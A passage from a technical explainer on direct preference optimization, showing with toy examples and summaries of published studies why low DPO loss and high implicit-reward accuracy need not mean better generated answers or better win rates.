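Both policies make $y_1$ three times as likely as $y_2$, so both have a margin of $\log 3$, the same loss, and the same ranking accuracy. But policy B generates $y_3$ 96 percent of the time, and the dataset contains no information about $y_3$. If $y_3$ is a bad answer, policy B is a much worse model.

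Reverse KL distinguishes the two policies, and so does the chosen answer's implicit reward, which appears in the DPO log. Neither measures whether $y_3$ is a good answer. If there were a second unseen answer, equally likely under the reference model, policy B could favour either one. Both versions of policy B would have the same loss, accuracies, logged rewards and KL in both directions, and only a person or a judge who read the answers could tell which version was better.

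No rater compared $y_3$ with $y_1$, so each policy's prediction about that pair is a guess. Under the Bradley–Terry model, policy B's implicit rewards predict that raters would prefer $y_3$ 97 percent of the time, while policy A's predict 25 percent. The DPO loss is the same for both policies. In RLHF, the reward model's score for $y_3$ would also be a guess, but the KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples, so it would penalize policy B's extra drift.

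### Many policies share the lowest loss

Rafailov and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their 2024 overoptimization paper. They write the dataset as a matrix with one row per pair and one column for every possible answer to every prompt. Each row has a 1 for the chosen answer, a −1 for the rejected one, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a row by the policy's log-ratios gives $\Delta$ for that pair, and the loss depends on the policy only through these products. Because there are far more columns than rows, many changes to the policy leave the loss unchanged.

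The result has two conditions:

1. Some change that leaves every $\Delta$ the same affects only answers in the dataset.
2. Every prompt has at least one possible answer outside the dataset.

Infinitely many policies then reach the lowest loss while giving probability to answers outside the dataset. The proof starts from one policy with the lowest loss and makes some dataset answers less likely without changing any $\Delta$. It gives the freed probability to an answer outside the dataset, which has a zero in every row and so can't affect the loss.

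Rafailov and colleagues consider the first condition harder to meet. In their example, the labels are contradictory, with $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$ in one pair and the reverse in another. If the reference model is uniform, the loss is lowest whenever the two answers are equally likely, so (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) are both optimal.

The first condition always holds, because lowering the log-probability of every dataset answer by the same amount leaves every difference unchanged. The contradictory labels matter because they give the DPO loss a minimum, which the IPO loss has with or without them.

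The result doesn't determine which of these policies training will produce. The simplest policy has one adjustable score per answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Gradient descent on the original pair raises the score of $y_1$, lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount and doesn't change that of $y_3$. When $y_1$ is three times as likely as $y_2$, the probabilities are (0.52, 0.17, 0.30). The loss is again 0.288, but the unseen answer $y_3$ has become slightly less likely, and the reverse KL is only 0.09 nats.

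Neural networks can behave worse than this. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose one of three actions at each step through a tree, much as a language model builds an answer token by token. They fine-tuned it on a preferred path, then trained it on a single preference between two paths. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, both paths became less likely and some other paths gained substantial probability.

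### How far the loss must fall to correct a ranking

The loss does not guarantee much about the dataset pairs either. As before, $c$ is the log-ratio by which the reference model favours the rejected answer. Let $u$ be the log-ratio by which the policy favours the chosen one. The reward margin is then

$$m = \beta(u + c).$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly when $u$ is at least zero, which means $m \ge \beta c$. The loss falls as $m$ rises, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if the loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gives:

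| $c$ (nats) | −20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss with a correct ranking | 2.127 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693. If the reference model already ranks a pair correctly by 20 nats, the loss can triple before the policy ranks it incorrectly. If the reference model is wrong by 20 nats, the loss must fall to 0.127 before the policy ranks the pair correctly, and if it is wrong by 50 nats, the loss must fall to 0.007. The invented pair in the first section had $c = 10$ and a loss of 0.474, above the 0.313 required for a correct ranking.

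Long answers can easily reach values like these. If each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability by about one nat, a chosen answer 20 tokens longer than the rejected one has $c = 20$ from length alone. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

The gradient weight on a pair also shrinks before the ranking flips. It is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at the threshold for $c = 20$ and 0.007 at the threshold for $c = 50$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises the loss threshold for $c = 20$ to 0.598, but $\Delta$ still has to rise by 20 nats.

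A policy can therefore have a lower average loss than another policy but also a lower ranking accuracy. Suppose $c$ is −20 for half the pairs and 20 for the other half, with $\beta = 0.1$. One policy has a margin of 1 on every pair, which gives a loss of 0.313, and ranks only the first half correctly. A second policy has a margin of 0.1 on the first half and 2.1 on the second. Its average loss is higher, at 0.380, but it ranks every pair correctly. Both policies have an implicit-reward accuracy of 100 percent.

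Chen and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, with three seeds each. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, most of the pairs that a policy ranked correctly were pairs its reference model had already ranked correctly.

With IPO, zero loss can even guarantee a wrong ranking. In the version that Tang and colleagues used, zero loss at $\beta = 0.1$ means that $\Delta$ is exactly 5 nats, so the policy still misranks every pair with $c$ above 5 nats.

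### What perfect training would achieve

Chen and colleagues also ask how many pairs a perfectly optimized policy would rank correctly. With $\alpha$ again the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer, their formula for the odds means that such a policy ranks a pair correctly when

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} > c.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, agreement among 80 percent of raters contributes 13.9 nats, which is enough to correct a pair with $c = 10$ but not one with $c = 20$. Agreement among 90 percent contributes 22.0 nats, which is enough to correct both. The idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that meet the condition.

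The table compares the idealized accuracy with the measured accuracy of four published models on AlpacaFarm pairs that several people rated. The idealized figures are medians over a range of $\beta$, and the length-normalized columns use the average log-probability per token.

| Ranking accuracy | Measured | Idealized | Measured, length-normalized | Idealized, length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
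| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |

The gap ranges from 19 points for Gemma with length normalization to 59 points for Llama 2 without it. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that real training ends far from the theoretical optimum.

The size of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table. When all raters agree, the formula gives infinite odds, so Chen and colleagues replace an $\alpha$ of 1 with a value just below it, which treats a unanimous preference as nearly certain. But if 80 percent of people prefer an answer, four raters will all choose it 41 percent of the time, so some of these pairs have much weaker support than that.

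The formula also describes a policy optimized on these same pairs, but the published models were trained on other data. The gap therefore reflects both incomplete optimization and a failure to generalize. DPO corrected only a small share of the wrong rankings on its own training pairs, which is clearer evidence of incomplete optimization.

### When a lower loss means a lower win rate

Ranking accuracy is still a score on dataset answers. Zhang and Ranganath compare the loss directly with win rate. They argue that preference learning should be judged by win rate, the only kind of score that meets their two conditions for an evaluation. They propose testing whether every improvement in a training objective improves the win rate, and whether the objective's best value gives the best possible win rate.

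DPO passes a version of the second test that allows for the KL penalty. With data on every possible answer, the policy that minimizes its loss is the same one RLHF aims for. DPO fails the first test, so the policy can get worse as the loss approaches its minimum.

A policy with lower loss can still win fewer comparisons, partly because the loss is computed on a fixed dataset. If policy B's probabilities in the three-answer example change to (0.04, 0.01, 0.95), its loss falls to 0.223, below policy A's 0.288. But if raters always prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ and $y_2$ to $y_3$, policy A wins 63 percent of comparisons with the reference model, while the modified policy B wins 20 percent.

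Fresh samples don't completely solve the problem. Zhang and Ranganath give an example in which one answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference model, and the loss uses the raters' exact preference probabilities. There are again three answers, and $\beta$ is 1. Raters prefer $a$ to $b$ 90 percent of the time and $b$ to $c$ 60 percent of the time.

| | Probabilities of $a$, $b$, $c$ | DPO loss | Win rate | Reverse KL |
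|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.69 | 50.0% | 0 |
| First policy | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Second policy | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 70.8% | 0.86 |

The first policy has the lower loss, but the second has a higher win rate and less drift. (Zhang and Ranganath print the second win rate as 0.70, but the probabilities give 0.708.)

The second policy has almost stopped writing $c$, the worst answer, which helps its win rate. But because the cut is so large, its implicit rewards predict a 97 percent preference for $b$ over $c$, when the true figure is 60 percent. The DPO loss penalizes this overconfidence more than the first policy's wrong ranking of $b$ and $c$. Unlike the win rate, which measures how often a policy writes good answers, the loss measures how well its implied preferences match the raters'.

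The second policy, which is the better one, also happens to have higher implicit-reward accuracy here, because it ranks all three pairs correctly. The differences are also small, at 1.5 points of win rate and 0.01 nats. The example disproves the guarantee but doesn't show that the problem is serious in practice.

Zhang and Ranganath also ran experiments with objectives that pass the first test, apart from a KL penalty. They used reinforcement learning to train Pythia 2.8B on variants of win rate in 72 settings. A trained judge model both relabelled the data and scored the results. Lower training loss went with higher test win rate, with a p-value of about 0.00008. Over 72 runs, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.45, which is moderate but clearly stronger than what the sweeps found for DPO.

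RLHF passes the test but still fell well short of its expected win rate, and replacing its learned reward model with the judge itself made the results worse. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the shortfall to such objectives being hard to optimize. DPO has weaker guarantees but is easier to train, and the theory doesn't establish which matters more.

Their case for win rate is also limited, because the uniqueness proof covers only evaluations based entirely on preference data. A developer who has other information, such as the correct answers to factual questions, has good reason to use it too.

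### High accuracy without a single correct answer

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a striking example of a policy that classifies answers well but generates bad ones. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Each prompt described a graph. The chosen answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer was an invalid ordering of the same points.

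They trained Pythia 1B on these pairs with the DPO loss. The model's implicit-reward accuracy reached 100 percent on the training pairs and 99.3 percent on the test pairs. When asked to write routes itself, the model wrote no correct route for any graph in either set.

A policy can have perfect accuracy and still rarely write a correct answer, because the implicit reward measures change from the reference model. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can give every correct answer a reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in $10^{20}$ attempts, a policy with perfect accuracy might still need more than $10^{15}$ attempts to write one.

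This example uses a real language model and ordinary training, but the researchers chose the task because finding an answer is much harder than checking one. In ordinary chat, the reference model often writes acceptable answers already, so a policy can improve considerably by producing them more often.

### Whether the implicit reward generalizes

If implicit-reward accuracy measured a general preference, it would stay high on new prompts and wording. One test is to compare the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which is the same language model with a small added output layer, trained to produce a score.

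Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit rewards using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained both kinds of reward on one of three preference datasets, then tested each on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. On the same dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52 percent of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90 percent of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percent lower on average and up to 7 percent lower.

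They also changed the prompts and the answers separately, using Gemma 2B. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B write the answers and GPT-4 label them. The implicit reward did worse in both tests. The second test is more relevant to a DPO run, because training changes the policy's answers to the same prompts.

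A further experiment suggests that the difference affects the final model. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds of DPO on new answers. An explicit reward model labelled these answers in one version, and the policy's own implicit reward labelled them in the other.

| Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
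|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward labels | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward labels | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The final difference is 2.7 points, which would be about 1.7 standard errors if the two scores were independent, but using the same prompts for both reduces the noise. The first two columns also show that a policy can improve considerably even if its implicit reward generalizes poorly.

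Razin and colleagues attribute the poor generalization to the implicit reward's dependence on the probabilities of particular tokens, which compete with each other. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer, it can make "Sure" less likely in that position, which can lower the reward of a paraphrase that starts with "Sure". An explicit reward model instead scores its internal representation of the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one usually raises the scores of the others.

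They prove an extreme version for one-token answers, assuming that training changes only the model's output layer. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities depends only on those two tokens' scores, so training never changes the scores of tokens that aren't in the dataset. Any two such tokens keep the same relative probability, so their implicit rewards are equal. If ties count as half correct, accuracy on these tokens stays at exactly 50 percent however long training continues. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

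Razin and colleagues tested this with longer answers and all parameters trainable. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, wrote four chosen answers that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, and trained four small models on them. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit reward's accuracy was only about 2 percent, far worse than guessing, so the preference had reversed when the wording changed.

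With ordinary preference data, the results were less extreme. These are average accuracies over six models with between one and eight billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Held-out pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (math problems) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
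| | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row supports the explanation best. After training on math problems, the implicit reward was almost perfect on held-out pairs from the same source and close to chance on math from another benchmark. The third row is evidence against the explanation, since the implicit reward was ten points better on math and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues don't explain this result and acknowledge that reliance on wording is probably not the only factor. Lin and colleagues worked mainly with chat and summaries, so their study doesn't contradict it.

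Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, while Lin and colleagues found near parity on average over their three training sets. Differences in models and training settings could explain the discrepancy.

The main risk in reading a DPO log is that high accuracy on held-out pairs may not carry over to the policy's own wording, because those pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs and share their style. This fits the finding by Tang and colleagues that implicit rewards ranked the policies' own answers no better than chance. A developer could test for this by having another model paraphrase a few hundred held-out pairs and measuring accuracy again. A large drop would suggest that the original accuracy depended on wording. The test requires no samples from the policy, but it doesn't measure how well the policy writes.

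### From possible failures to likely ones

The proofs show that a policy with low loss and high accuracy can write bad answers, but not how often training produces such a policy. Policy B is a valid counterexample even if no DPO run reaches it, and the simple three-score policy did not reach it.

The result on multiple minima also assumes that each answer's probability can change independently. A real model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so it can't adjust them one by one. This sharing may protect the policy, because training on tens of thousands of pairs also affects similar answers that are not in the dataset. It can also do harm, as the reversed preferences on paraphrases show. Which effect dominates depends on the model and the data, and can only be determined by measurement. The loss threshold of Chen and colleagues doesn't need the independence assumption, because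 it follows from the definition of the loss and holds for any model.

Measuring reverse KL narrows the range of possible failures. Suppose the reference model writes some kind of bad answer with probability $\varepsilon$ and the policy writes it with probability $q$. A standard inequality gives

$$q\log\frac{q}{\varepsilon} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon} \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

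If the reference model writes such an answer once in a thousand attempts, a policy with a reverse KL of 0.5 nats can write it at most 13 percent of the time. At 5 nats, the limit is almost 80 percent. The small GPT-2 model that Amini and colleagues trained with DPO had drifted 6.76 nats.
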